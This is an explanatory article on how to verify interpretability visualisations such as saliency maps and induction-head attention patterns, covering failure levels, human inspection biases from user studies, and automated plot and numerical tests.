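# Checking interpretability visualisations: human inspection and automated tests against expected patterns

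## What does it mean for an interpretability visualisation to be correct?

An interpretability visualisation is a picture computed from a neural network's internals or gradients to show how the network works. A modern network turns input into output through millions or billions of numerical weights. Nobody can read these directly, so researchers and developers visualise parts of the computation instead, such as the words a language model used or the pixels that changed an image classifier's score. These pictures are harder to check than ordinary charts because there is usually no independent record of what they should look like. People often accept one because it shows the pattern they expected.

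### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels or other input features that supposedly matter for a model's output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) derives the basic version from a simple case. Suppose a classifier scores an image I for a class c with a linear formula, S_c(I) = w_c·I + b_c. The size of each entry in w_c then says how much the corresponding pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but near any particular image I₀ a linear formula approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

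w = ∂S_c/∂I, taken at I₀.

A large derivative at a pixel means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. *SmoothGrad* (2017) shows an example map for the class "gazelle", in which lighter pixels have larger derivatives. The map is noisy and agrees only roughly with the regions a person would pick out as meaningful.

Partly because of this noise, many people use a coarser, related method called Grad-CAM, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes in three steps. The program takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel of a late layer, where a channel is a small grid of responses to one learned feature. It then averages each channel's gradients into a single weight. Finally, it computes the weighted sum of the channels and discards negative values. The result is a blurry heat map that can be stretched over the photograph.

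### Attention patterns and induction heads

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, a transformer's attention heads each compute a weighted average of information from positions in the text. A head's attention pattern is the grid of those weights. Each row is a position that receives information, each column is a position it comes from, and every row sums to one. In GPT-type models, information moves only forwards through the text, so the upper right triangle of the grid is empty. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for a software library that exposes model internals, points this out beside its first plot.

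*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses the example text "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", in which the model splits each "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". In the heat map of one head, the row for the second "D" is bright at the column of the first "urs", and the row for the second "urs" is bright at the first "ley". The bright cells form short diagonal strokes well away from the main diagonal. The heat map of a head in the layer below has one long line directly under the main diagonal, because that head attends at every position to the previous token.

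The head with the short strokes is an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines this type of head by its behaviour on random tokens that repeat. The tokens need to be random because in ordinary prose a cruder head could succeed by attending to any earlier word that plausibly comes next.

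The smallest useful version of that test is the six-token sequence A B C A B C. This is the attention matrix of an ideal induction head on it:

| From ↓ / to → | A (1) | B (2) | C (3) | A (4) | B (5) | C (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A (4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
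| C (6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second A attends to the first B, the second B to the first C, and the second C to the second A, which followed the first C. These three cells form a diagonal stripe two places below the main diagonal. In general, if the repeating block has n tokens, the stripe is n − 1 places below the main diagonal.

In the first three rows, nothing has repeated yet, so there is no match to find, but the weights in each row must still sum to one. The weight usually goes to the first position. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes the common reading of this as a "resting" operation. Many models place a special start token at the front of the text, and that token then receives the weight. In experiments in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), models trained without a start token still attended heavily to whatever came first, though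 slightly less strongly. Because the example is short, the resting cell in row three, column one happens to line up with the stripe, so a viewer sees a line of four cells, of which only three involve induction.

Real induction heads come fairly close to the ideal pattern. In the single-author preprint *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) fed GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B a start token followed by two copies of a random sequence. The induction heads' attention stayed on the start token during the first copy, and between 0.84 and 0.93 of it fell on the stripe during the second.

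### Four levels of correctness

"The picture is right" can mean four things, and each can fail while the other three hold.

At the lowest level, the drawing is correct if the image on the screen represents the numbers the program holds. If someone swaps the axes of the matrix above, the stripe moves to the upper right triangle. That is obviously wrong for a GPT-type model, but it looks normal for a model that reads in both directions, where both triangles may contain weights. Errors caused by colour scales are harder to notice. If a head puts 0.2 of its attention on the stripe and 0.8 on the first position, a scale that reaches full colour at 0.2 makes the stripe as dark as an ideal head's. Saliency maps have a similar problem when the software stretches each map so that its brightest pixel is white, because a map of negligible derivatives then looks as bright as any other. Labels are part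 of the drawing too. The TransformerLens notebook describes switching off head 7 in a layer, but its code switches off head 8. The printed rise in the model's prediction error, from 3.999 to 4.117, is therefore correct but attributed to the wrong head.

The computation must also be correct, meaning that it produces the numbers the method prescribes. The classic error is an index that is off by one. TransformerLens adds a start token to every prompt by default and warns users that this can cause such errors. The prompt A B C A B C then becomes seven tokens, and every position shifts by one. A program that still reads the three cells of the six-token stripe gets 0, 1 and 1 from a perfect induction head, instead of three 1s.

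That slip hides a real pattern, but an index error can also create a false one. Suppose a programmer cuts the seven-by-seven matrix back to six by six by removing the start token from the columns but the last token from the rows. A head that always attends to the previous token then appears to attend two places back. Its picture has the same line of four cells as the ideal induction head's, and the only sign of the error is that the top two rows are blank.

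A visualisation can also be accurately computed and well drawn but come from a method that does not measure what its users think it measures. For saliency maps, the standard example is a map that does not depend on the model. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes tests in which many methods produced almost the same map after experimenters replaced all the model's trained weights. Debugging would not fix this, because the code did what its designers intended.

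The last level is the conclusion a viewer draws. Leavitt and Morcos describe a heat map that highlights a cat's ears, from which a viewer concludes that the network recognises cats by their ears. The derivatives support only a narrower claim, that small changes to those pixels would move the score. *Introduction to Computer Vision* makes the same jump in passing when it describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at".

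Readers can overstate what the induction stripe shows in at least three ways. The simplest is to mistake a positional head for an induction head. A head that ignores the tokens and always attends two places back, or to the first position when it can't, produces exactly the matrix above. To tell the two apart, you have to change the length of the repeated block. On A B C D A B C D, the induction head's stripe moves to three places back, while the positional head's stays at two.

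Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to do both prefix matching, which is the attention behaviour in the stripe, and copying, which means raising the probability of the token it attends to. An attention pattern shows only prefix matching. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found a head that helps with translation and scores 0.85 on prefix matching but 0.20 on copying. Another head, which repeats text literally, scores 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. They count both as induction heads, although the one with the better stripe is much weaker at copying.

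The strongest conclusion is that the head matters to the model's behaviour, for example that it accounts for the model's ability to use earlier text. Supporting this conclusion requires intervening on the model. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small models and measured what was lost, and they call these removals by far their strongest evidence. They did no removals on their largest models, where they rate the evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability as "medium" and correlational.

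### What a match is worth

An expected pattern is the shape or values a visualisation should show if both the tool and the hypothesis are right. In human inspection, a person judges the visualisation by looking at it, usually with such a pattern in mind. In an expected-pattern test, a program compares the visualisation with the pattern and returns either a score or a pass/fail result. The TransformerLens notebook uses both methods for induction heads. It computes a stripe score for every head in GPT-2, then plots the highest-scoring head so that the reader can see the stripe.

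The expected picture follows only if all four levels are in order, and this is why a match counts in favour of all of them at once. How much it counts is a question of probabilities. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem,

odds of "no fault" after a match = odds before × P(match | no fault) ÷ P(match | some fault).

The numerator is close to one, since the pattern is by construction what a faultless tool would show for a true hypothesis. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the denominator, which is how often a faulty chain would yield the same picture. In a GPT-type model, swapped axes would almost never produce the stripe, so the stripe is good evidence against them. It would still appear with a saturated colour scale or a head that fails to copy, so it is no evidence against either of those faults. The denominator is higher still for the gazelle. Gradient methods tend to emphasise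 edges, as Leavitt and Morcos note, and an animal's outline consists of edges, so a map may well trace the gazelle whatever the network has learned.

Because the evidence is spread over four levels, it doesn't prove that any one of them is correct. A viewer who sees the stripe cannot rule out two errors that cancel out. An automated test that reads the matrix before it is plotted doesn't check the drawing either. When the picture doesn't match the expected pattern, the cause is just as hard to locate. In Li's measurements on ordinary text, three of GPT-2's induction heads kept between 0.79 and 0.97 of their attention on the start token. Their pictures show hardly any stripe because the text contained nothing for the heads to match, not because of a fault in the tool or the hypothesis.

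### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Of the four levels, a fault in the drawing, the computation or the method makes a picture unfaithful, but a viewer can draw a wrong conclusion from a perfectly faithful picture. Plausibility depends on the viewer as much as on the picture, and vividness increases it. Leavitt and Morcos observe that a striking graphic can produce a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate.

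Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show that a visualisation can help its users without showing how the model reached its answer. The system highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, so the system would do well in a user study.

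From such cases they conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the interpretation. They also reject comparison with human-provided answers, since a model may reach its output, right or wrong, by a route no person would take. The objection is hard to answer when someone approves a saliency map because it highlights the gazelle, since the expected pattern there is where a person would look. It has less force against the stripe, which follows from the definition of an induction head and an artificial input, and does not resemble how people naturally read A B C A B C. A person who checks for the stripe is comparing the matrix with a prediction, and a program can make the same comparison.

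An attention matrix records exactly the weights the model used, but whether those weights explain the model's output needs a separate test. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that attention is faithful by definition, and cite several studies that cast doubt on it as an explanation. They also expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input than judge it faithful or not. Such measures remain unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem that researchers can assess only through indirect proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions depending on the task or model.

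## Does knowing the expected pattern bias the person who looks?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. A person who checks an attention pattern for the induction stripe is exposed to this bias because they know beforehand what a good result would look like. Experiments have found that people make large errors when reading plots and heat maps, but those errors have several causes, and the participants were rarely people who build or check interpretability tools.

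### How a known pattern steers the check

Knowing the expected pattern can bias which pictures a viewer chooses to open, before they have judged any of them. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, and each produces a new attention pattern for every text, so nobody looks at them all. A researcher who wants to see induction heads opens the heads where they expect the stripe and feeds in text that repeats. This is a sensible way to find the stripe, but it doesn't show whether the stripe also appears where it would be a sign of trouble, such as in text with no repetition.

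A viewer who stops at the first good example also changes what the example is worth. Suppose a broken tool draws something stripe-like for 2 per cent of heads, purely by accident. If the viewer names one head in advance and the stripe appears there, the match is strong evidence. A working tool would almost certainly have produced it and the broken one had a 2 per cent chance, so the match multiplies the odds of "no fault" by about 50. Now suppose the viewer goes through the heads until one shows a stripe. If the accidents are independent, the chance that the broken tool supplies at least one among 144 heads is

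1 − 0.98¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.95.

The match now multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, but the figure in the paper is the same in both cases, a single head with a clear stripe. A viewer can overstate the evidence in this way without being prejudiced or careless, simply by searching until they find a match and then forgetting to count the failures.

A viewer who believes the hypothesis can readily explain pictures that don't fit it. They might say that the head is "resting" when it puts its weight on the first token, that the text contained nothing to match, or that this head does something else. Any of these can be true, and the second was true in Li's measurements on ordinary text. The viewer can also check them. For example, if a head rests because the text has no repetition, its stripe should appear once the text repeats. The viewer is biased if they accept an explanation without checking it and never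 demand a comparable explanation for the pictures that did fit.

The same bias affects debugging. If an off-by-one error hides the expected stripe, the programmer rechecks the code. But when the misaligned cut described earlier makes a previous-token head look like an induction head, the programmer sees the pattern they hoped for and stops looking for errors.

Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research invites this kind of mistake. They blame vivid graphics, which can give a false sense of understanding, and the habit of not stating what the result should look like if the hypothesis is false. Many studies of saliency maps had no baseline for comparison. A researcher who hasn't considered what a map would look like for a network that ignores the gazelle can't tell whether a gazelle-shaped map is evidence of anything. Inspection then becomes what they call a "Rorschach test", after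 the inkblots in which people see what is on their minds. The researcher also has many small decisions left to make after seeing the data. For the stripe, these would include which head to show, which text to use, and how dark a diagonal has to be before it counts.

Their remedy is to write hypotheses that a test could prove false. Their example concerns neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves. The weak hypothesis predicts only that such neurons exist, so one good picture can satisfy it. The strong hypothesis predicts how much accuracy the network should lose on round objects when someone disables its curve neurons, and is compared with a rival hypothesis that makes a different prediction. For induction heads, the weak hypothesis is "some head shows a stripe". A stronger one is the prediction described earlier, that the stripe shifts when the repeated block gets longer.

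Leavitt and Morcos wrote a position paper and did not test any viewers. Their main evidence about inspection is that researchers widely adopted saliency maps that later failed the weight-replacement tests described earlier. This shows that wrong pictures can pass inspection, but it would take experiments on people to find out whether viewers' expectations were the reason.

### Belief and attention in ordinary plots

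When someone approves a picture they should have rejected, the cause may be confirmation bias, over-trust or inattention, and the three can look identical from the outside. Over-trust means relying on the tool more than it deserves, whatever the person believed beforehand. Inattention means the person's attention or effort was elsewhere. To attribute the error to confirmation bias, an experimenter has to show that a belief caused it, ideally by varying the belief while keeping the picture fixed.

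Studies of ordinary charts come closest to isolating the effect of belief. In *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?* (2022), Xiong, Stokes and colleagues had crowd workers estimate correlations in scatter plots. The same plots appeared with meaningful labels, such as the number of environmental regulations and air quality, and with axes labelled only X and Y. People overestimated the correlation by about 0.1 when they believed the two named quantities were strongly related, and underestimated it by about as much when they believed them unrelated. They were more accurate with the plain labels. Since the dots did not change, this is confirmation bias in the strict sense, and it affected a reading of the data that people would normally consider objective.

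An error of that size could matter when a stripe is faint and the viewer has to decide by eye whether the diagonal is dark enough, but it would not make anyone see a stripe in a blank matrix. An expert's belief about a head is likely to be firmer than a crowd worker's belief about air quality, though we can't tell from the experiment whether expertise strengthens or counteracts the effect.

Xiong, van Weelden and Franconeri (2019) studied a related problem in *The Curse of Knowledge in Visual Data Communication*. They told participants a background story about political events, then showed them a graph of polling data in which the story made one feature stand out. Participants predicted what viewers who had not heard the story would notice, and they tended to pick the same feature, despite instructions to ignore what they knew. This bias affects judgements about other viewers more than judgements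 about the data, so it is relevant to the common practice of asking a colleague to confirm a picture. The researcher who prepared the figure will tend to think the expected pattern is plain to anyone, and a colleague who has read the caption first also knows what to look for.

Looking for one thing can also make people miss another. For *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher invented a dataset of the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on a particular day, with men and women in separate files. They asked one group of students to consider three hypotheses, including that men and women differ in their average number of steps. They gave the other group no hypotheses and asked only what they concluded from the data. When steps are plotted against body mass index, the points form a picture of a gorilla. Yanai and Lercher later reported in *The data-hypothesis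 conversation* that students without hypotheses were almost five times as likely to find it.

*The data-hypothesis relationship* objects that missing an irrelevant gorilla is a poor stand-in for missing a scientific insight, much as a meteorologist loses nothing by overlooking a gorilla-shaped cloud. It also describes the design as misdirection, since the experimenters gave one group a task that drew attention away from the picture. In addition, the hypotheses concerned means and correlations, which a student can compute without drawing a scatter plot, so some of those who missed the gorilla may never have plotted the data.

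The study therefore shows that the students were inattentive, not that they misread evidence in favour of a hypothesis. The gorilla had no bearing on whether any of the three hypotheses was true. The critics' first objection is weaker when someone is checking a tool, because unexpected features are often relevant. In the misaligned matrix, for example, the only clue is in the top two rows, and a viewer told to "find the stripe" has no particular reason to look there.

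### Accepting explanations of wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) set out to measure confirmation bias in people who view explanations of image classifiers. They ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, 950 in total. In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph and a picture explaining the model's prediction, then rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants could not simply rely on what they knew about birds or household objects.

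They tested four kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM produces the blurry heat maps described earlier. BagNet is a classifier that collects evidence from small patches of the image and shows it as a heat map for each class. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the photograph with stored patches from training images, and ProtoTree arranges the comparisons as a series of yes-or-no decisions. The table gives the share of predictions that participants believed. The last column gives the difference, which would be 100 points for a perfect judge.

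| Explanation and images | Believed when the model was right | Believed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM, general objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, general objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

On average, participants believed about 60 per cent of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the design doesn't support such a specific label. Participants had stated no belief about any photograph that the explanation could confirm. At most, they assumed that the model is usually right, which would lead them to answer "correct" more than half the time. The researchers also didn't include a group that judged predictions without explanations, because the class names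 were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge by. The study therefore can't show that the pictures made anyone more trusting. It shows that people tended to accept predictions, which is closer to over-trust. The small differences in the last column are the more serious finding, because they mean that the pictures barely helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

The distinction task removes much of the temptation to say yes, because participants had to choose the correct prediction from four for the same photograph, each with its own explanation. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants chose correctly in 71.2 per cent of cases when the model's own prediction was right, but in 26.4 per cent when it was wrong, barely above chance. The corresponding figures for BagNet were 45.6 and 32.0 per cent. The explanations were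 therefore least useful when the model was wrong, which is when someone checking it would need them.

Some of these failures had nothing to do with belief. BagNet always predicts the class whose heat map contains the most evidence, so participants could have identified its prediction by picking the reddest of the four maps. On birds, they did so in 50.4 per cent of cases when the model was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong. The maps for the leading classes apparently looked too similar to compare by eye.

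In one variation, the researchers told participants what the photograph contained. This is the closest they came to giving participants an expected pattern, since someone who knows the picture contains a dog may expect the heat to fall on the dog. Accuracy fell slightly. Kim and colleagues suggest that the labels made people favour maps that lined up well with the object, even where this was a poor guide to the right answer. Their other measurements give this idea little support. They scored how well the Grad-CAM maps were centred on the object and found that the scores had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the agreement task and no meaningful relationship with their choices in the distinction task.

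The crowd workers rated their own knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics, and a typical session lasted between about 7 and 14 minutes. An interpretability researcher would know how BagNet chooses a class and would have far more time. But a researcher would still have difficulty comparing similar heat maps by eye, because expertise in machine learning doesn't improve eyesight.

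### Noticing a problem and approving anyway

Data scientists are closer to the people who use these tools at work. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 of them explore a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Six had plots from a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input feature, and five had plots from SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average, which produced a spike at 38 in the plot of age against predicted income.

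Only four of the 11 participants reacted to the spike, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant noticed that the data contained three different names for the same category of government job. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six planted issues, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant accepted the spike with the comment "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another found that averages in the data agreed with the SHAP plot and declared everything good. This comparison could not have revealed the fault, because the averages and the plot came from the same altered data.

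Nobody had told these participants to expect a spike, so their errors did not start as confirmation bias. They trusted the tool, partly because it was popular and publicly available, and some then invented reasons for what it displayed. A viewer who explains away a missing stripe does something similar, but to protect a hypothesis rather than to excuse the tool.

The researchers then ran a preregistered survey, committing to their main comparisons before analysing the results, and kept 197 usable responses. About half the participants saw manipulated plots, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important, and vice versa. This is a fault at the drawing level of the four levels of correctness, since the bars were accurate but the labels were wrong.

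Most people have some idea of what makes a high income likely, so the manipulated plots contradicted their expectations. Participants who saw them were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, no more likely to voice suspicion about the tool or the data, and no less willing to call the model ready for deployment. Across all conditions, about two thirds gave it a favourable deployment rating. One participant who saw scrambled SHAP plots listed education, a full-time job, marriage and race as signs of high income and concluded that this "makes actual sense".

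Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap between noticing and acting in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80 per cent of whom had some experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells image classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predicted breed and a saliency map, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready to sell. One model was normal. Three others had faults: randomised training labels, a last layer reset to random weights, or training photographs in which each breed always appeared against the same background, such as beagles in a canyon and Yorkshire terriers in bamboo. In the fifth condition, a normal model received breeds it had never been trained on.

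Participants firmly rejected the models with random labels or a reset layer, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong; the maps had little influence. The background model was a better test of inspection because its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs, so it could predict the right breeds by relying on the backgrounds. For each of the three mapping methods, most participants said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Even so, they did not reject this model as decisively as the other faulty ones, and some recommended it.

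How much the maps helped depended on the method. With plain gradient maps, the average rating fell from 3.88 for the normal model to 2.35 for the background model, and with SmoothGrad it fell from 3.77 to 1.98. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank or neutral image to the photograph, it rose from 2.81 to 3.05. The authors did not report a test of this difference, which may well be due to chance, but it gives no sign that these maps helped anyone spot the fault.

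This experiment doesn't show confirmation bias either, since nobody tried to make participants hope for a particular map. If anything, expectation was useful with the two gradient methods, because people knew where the dog was and marked down a model that seemed to use the scenery.

Expectations can also mislead people who are judging the mapping software. In a related experiment with birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that a classifier trained with fixed backgrounds relied on them, so the maps were accurate when they unexpectedly emphasised those backgrounds. A developer who tests the software by checking that "the heat should fall on the dog" would conclude that working code was broken, and might keep changing it until the maps looked right even though the model was bad.

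### Pictures that save effort

People may also miss faults because a ready-made picture lets them finish early. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners, using the same income data and the planted spike at age 38. A control group of 25 worked in an ordinary programming notebook and had to produce any explanations themselves. The others were given plots from a generalised additive model, plots from SHAP, or one of two interactive dashboards built on the same methods.

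All participants answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Each question included a wrong answer that a quick look at the plot would suggest. In one, participants saw bars for the contributions of a person's features and had to work out the model's prediction. This required adding up all the bars, but it was tempting to rely on one large negative bar, the intercept, which is the model's starting value before any feature contributions are added.

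The control group got 59 per cent of the answers right, while the four groups with interpretability tools got between 41 and 44 per cent. The control group also spent about 20 minutes on the questions on average, compared with 3 to 5 minutes for the others. When people with the tools chose a plausible wrong answer, they mostly chose the one that looked most obvious in the plot. The interactive dashboards, which the researchers had hoped would make people think more carefully, took more effort to use and did not improve accuracy.

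Kaur and colleagues explain the result as satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. This is closer to inattention than to confirmation bias. The comparison is also ambiguous, because the control group had no ready-made pictures and had to work through the data to get any. Either difference could have made them more accurate, and the second seems a good candidate, since they wrote their own code and read the documentation far more often than the others.

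For researchers checking their own tools, the implications of this result therefore depend on how they check. Someone who writes the analysis code and inspects the raw attention weights is working much like the control group, while someone who opens a finished dashboard, sees a dark diagonal and moves on is working like the people who did worse. The same researcher may do both on different days, and the quick look is more likely when the picture is familiar and looks as expected.

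### Expectation is also expertise

People should still know what a visualisation ought to look like before they check it. A radiologist who knows what a healthy lung looks like sees a shadow that a novice would miss, and someone who has seen hundreds of attention patterns will notice at once if the stripe of a GPT-type model turns up in the upper right triangle. One of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed in 2020 said that without a hypothesis, "it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me."

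The experiments give this reply some support. In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. But the correlations with confidence were weak, at −0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the model, so experience accounted for only about 3 and 7 per cent of the variation between people. The researchers had not registered these exploratory analyses in advance. One participant with two months' experience was worried by the bump in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in scrambled plots. In exploratory analyses of the 2024 experiment, researchers found no sign that experience or a better understanding of the tool protected people from hasty answers.

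General experience with machine learning is only a rough substitute for knowing in detail what a particular picture should look like, though, and none of these experiments measured that knowledge. Nor did any of them ask interpretability researchers to check tools they had built to test their own hypotheses. Such researchers have more relevant knowledge than any of the participants and more reason to want the pattern to appear, and we can't tell from the results which matters more. An experiment could test this by giving them a mixture of sound and faulty pictures, without saying which were which, and counting both how often they rejected sound pictures and how often they accepted faulty ones. Expertise should reduce both kinds of error, whereas a bias towards the expected pattern would make them reject fewer sound pictures but accept more faulty ones.

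Some faults are also too subtle for any viewer to find by comparing a picture with an expected one. Adebayo and colleagues made saliency maps for small images of clothing using two models, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The plain gradient maps from the two models looked much alike, scoring 0.70 on a measure of visual similarity where identical images score 1, but their rankings of pixels by importance were almost uncorrelated (0.001). A person looking for the outline of a shoe could be satisfied with either map.

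In other cases the faulty picture matches the expected pattern, as with the positional head and the saturated colour scale described earlier. Knowing the stripe well doesn't help the viewer catch these faults, and may lead them to approve the picture faster. It helps to know what the likely faults look like. A researcher who has seen a misaligned matrix will check the top two rows, and one who suspects a positional head will try a longer block.

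## How are the plotting code and the numbers behind it tested?

Developers mainly test plotting code by comparing the finished image with one they approved earlier, or by checking the numbers that go into it. Both kinds of test can find faults that a viewer would overlook, but they cover only the drawing and the computation, so a saliency map that doesn't depend on the model can still pass.

### Comparing a plot with an approved image

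A baseline image is a stored picture, once approved, with which a program compares later outputs of the same plotting code. One tool for this is pytest-mpl, an add-on to the Python test runner pytest that works with the plotting library Matplotlib. A developer first writes a short function that draws a figure from fixed data. They then run the tests with an option that saves the figure as a baseline image, look at it, and store it alongside the code if they are satisfied. On later runs, the program draws the figure again and compares the two images. As pytest-mpl's *Configuration* explains, it reads each image as an array of colour values between 0 and 255 and calculates their root mean square (RMS) difference:

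RMS = √(mean of (new value − baseline value)²).

The test fails if the RMS exceeds a tolerance, which is 2 by default.

This is a strict limit. If a fraction p of the pixels turn from white to black and the rest stay the same, the RMS is 255√p, so the test fails once about 0.006 per cent of the pixels have changed, or some 30 pixels in an 800 by 600 image. If a black-and-white attention plot takes up half of the image and a programming error moves the three stripe cells for A B C A B C one column to the left, six of the 36 cells change colour and the RMS is about 74. In a plot of two copies of a 50-token block, the same error moves the stripe from 49 to 50 places below the main diagonal. Few people would notice this, but the RMS is still about 18. The developer has to keep the tolerance low to catch such errors. Sample code in the documentation sets it to 20, which would let the shifted stripe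 in the 50-token plot pass.

A pass means that the picture has not changed by more than the tolerance. Usage notes for the plugin from Matplotlib describe passing images as "correct", but they are only as correct as the baseline, which a person approved by looking at it. That approval has all the weaknesses of human inspection. Suppose a developer draws the misaligned matrix described earlier, in which a previous-token head looks like an induction head, and approves it because it shows the stripe. The test will keep passing until someone fixes the code, at which point it will fail.

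Baseline tests also raise false alarms. Matplotlib uses a separate library, FreeType, to draw letters, and different versions smooth the edges slightly differently. A figure full of text can therefore fail on a colleague's computer even if the plotting code hasn't changed. The pytest-mpl documentation recommends fixing the versions of both libraries, or alternatively raising the tolerance or removing titles and axis tick labels. Removing labels is a problem for interpretability plots because feature names on a bar chart are usually tick labels. A test that removes them would pass every scrambled plot in the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues.

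The developer may instead replace the baselines. In syrupy-matplotlib, a newer plugin whose default tolerance is zero, a single command regenerates them. This is convenient after a change of font library, but if the code has also gained a bug since the last run, the command saves the faulty plots as baselines too. To avoid this, someone has to check the differences before accepting them, which again means inspecting pictures they expect to be fine.

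A test suite can also run plotting code without checking the plot. If a developer forgets to turn on image comparison in pytest-mpl, the tests still run, but pytest-mpl closes each figure without comparing it to anything. In shapviz, an R package that draws SHAP plots, the tests of the basic example check that the functions for waterfall, force and importance plots return an object of the right type. These checks would catch a crash, but a chart with the wrong labels would still pass.

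### Checking the numbers

Fonts don't affect tests on the data. Many of these tests check invariants, which are properties that must hold whatever the model has learned. For example, an attention pattern for six tokens must have six rows and six columns. Every weight must lie between zero and one, and every row must sum to one, apart from rounding. In a GPT-type model, every cell above the main diagonal must be zero. A program can check these properties for every head and every text.

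SHAP attributions must sum to the model's output minus the base value, which is the model's average output. If the base value is 0.24 and the output is 0.50, the attributions must add up to 0.26. Integrated Gradients attributions, summed over all pixels, should equal the score for the photograph minus the score for the blank or neutral image at the start of the path. A plain gradient map has no fixed total, so the program checks the derivative for a single pixel instead. It raises and lowers that pixel by a small amount ε, divides the difference between the two scores by 2ε, and compares the result with the derivative the tool reported.

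Invariants leave many faults undetected because wrong numbers can satisfy them too. If a programmer swaps the attributions for age and education, the total is still 0.26. If they shift the induction stripe by one column, each row still sums to one and the upper triangle is still empty. Catching these errors requires a test with a known answer. For example, a programmer can type in the ideal matrix for A B C A B C, pass it through the code that trims and labels attention patterns, and check that every weight ends up in the right cell.

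The known answer has to be right, but the same person often writes both the code and the test. Someone who thinks that an induction head attends to the earlier copy of the current token, rather than to the token after that copy, will put the stripe one column too far left in both, and the test will pass. Deriving the answer from the published definition is safer, ideally if done by someone who has not read the code. A second test can feed in the wrong stripe on purpose and check that the program rejects it.

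A test that checks the matrix before plotting can't find a fault in the plotting function. A Matplotlib figure keeps the array it draws, along with its colour limits and tick labels, so a test can read these from the finished figure instead. This checks much of the drawing without comparing pixels, although it would still miss a label that covers part of the plot.

Numerical checks can't find an error like the wrong head number in the TransformerLens notebook, because the mistake is in the text. The developer can prevent it by generating the number in the text from the same variable that selects the head.

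### Testing how the picture should change

Often nobody knows the correct output. A developer can't specify the right attention pattern for an arbitrary paragraph in advance, because the tool is meant to find it. A metamorphic test instead changes the input in a known way and checks how the output changes. McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020) adapted this technique to charts in *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*. They call a chart a "mirage" if it seems to support a message that a closer look at the data or the design would undermine.

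Let v be the process that turns data and a chart design into a picture. The test makes a change α to the input x and states in advance what change ω this should make to the picture. The chart passes if

v(α(x)) = ω(v(x)),

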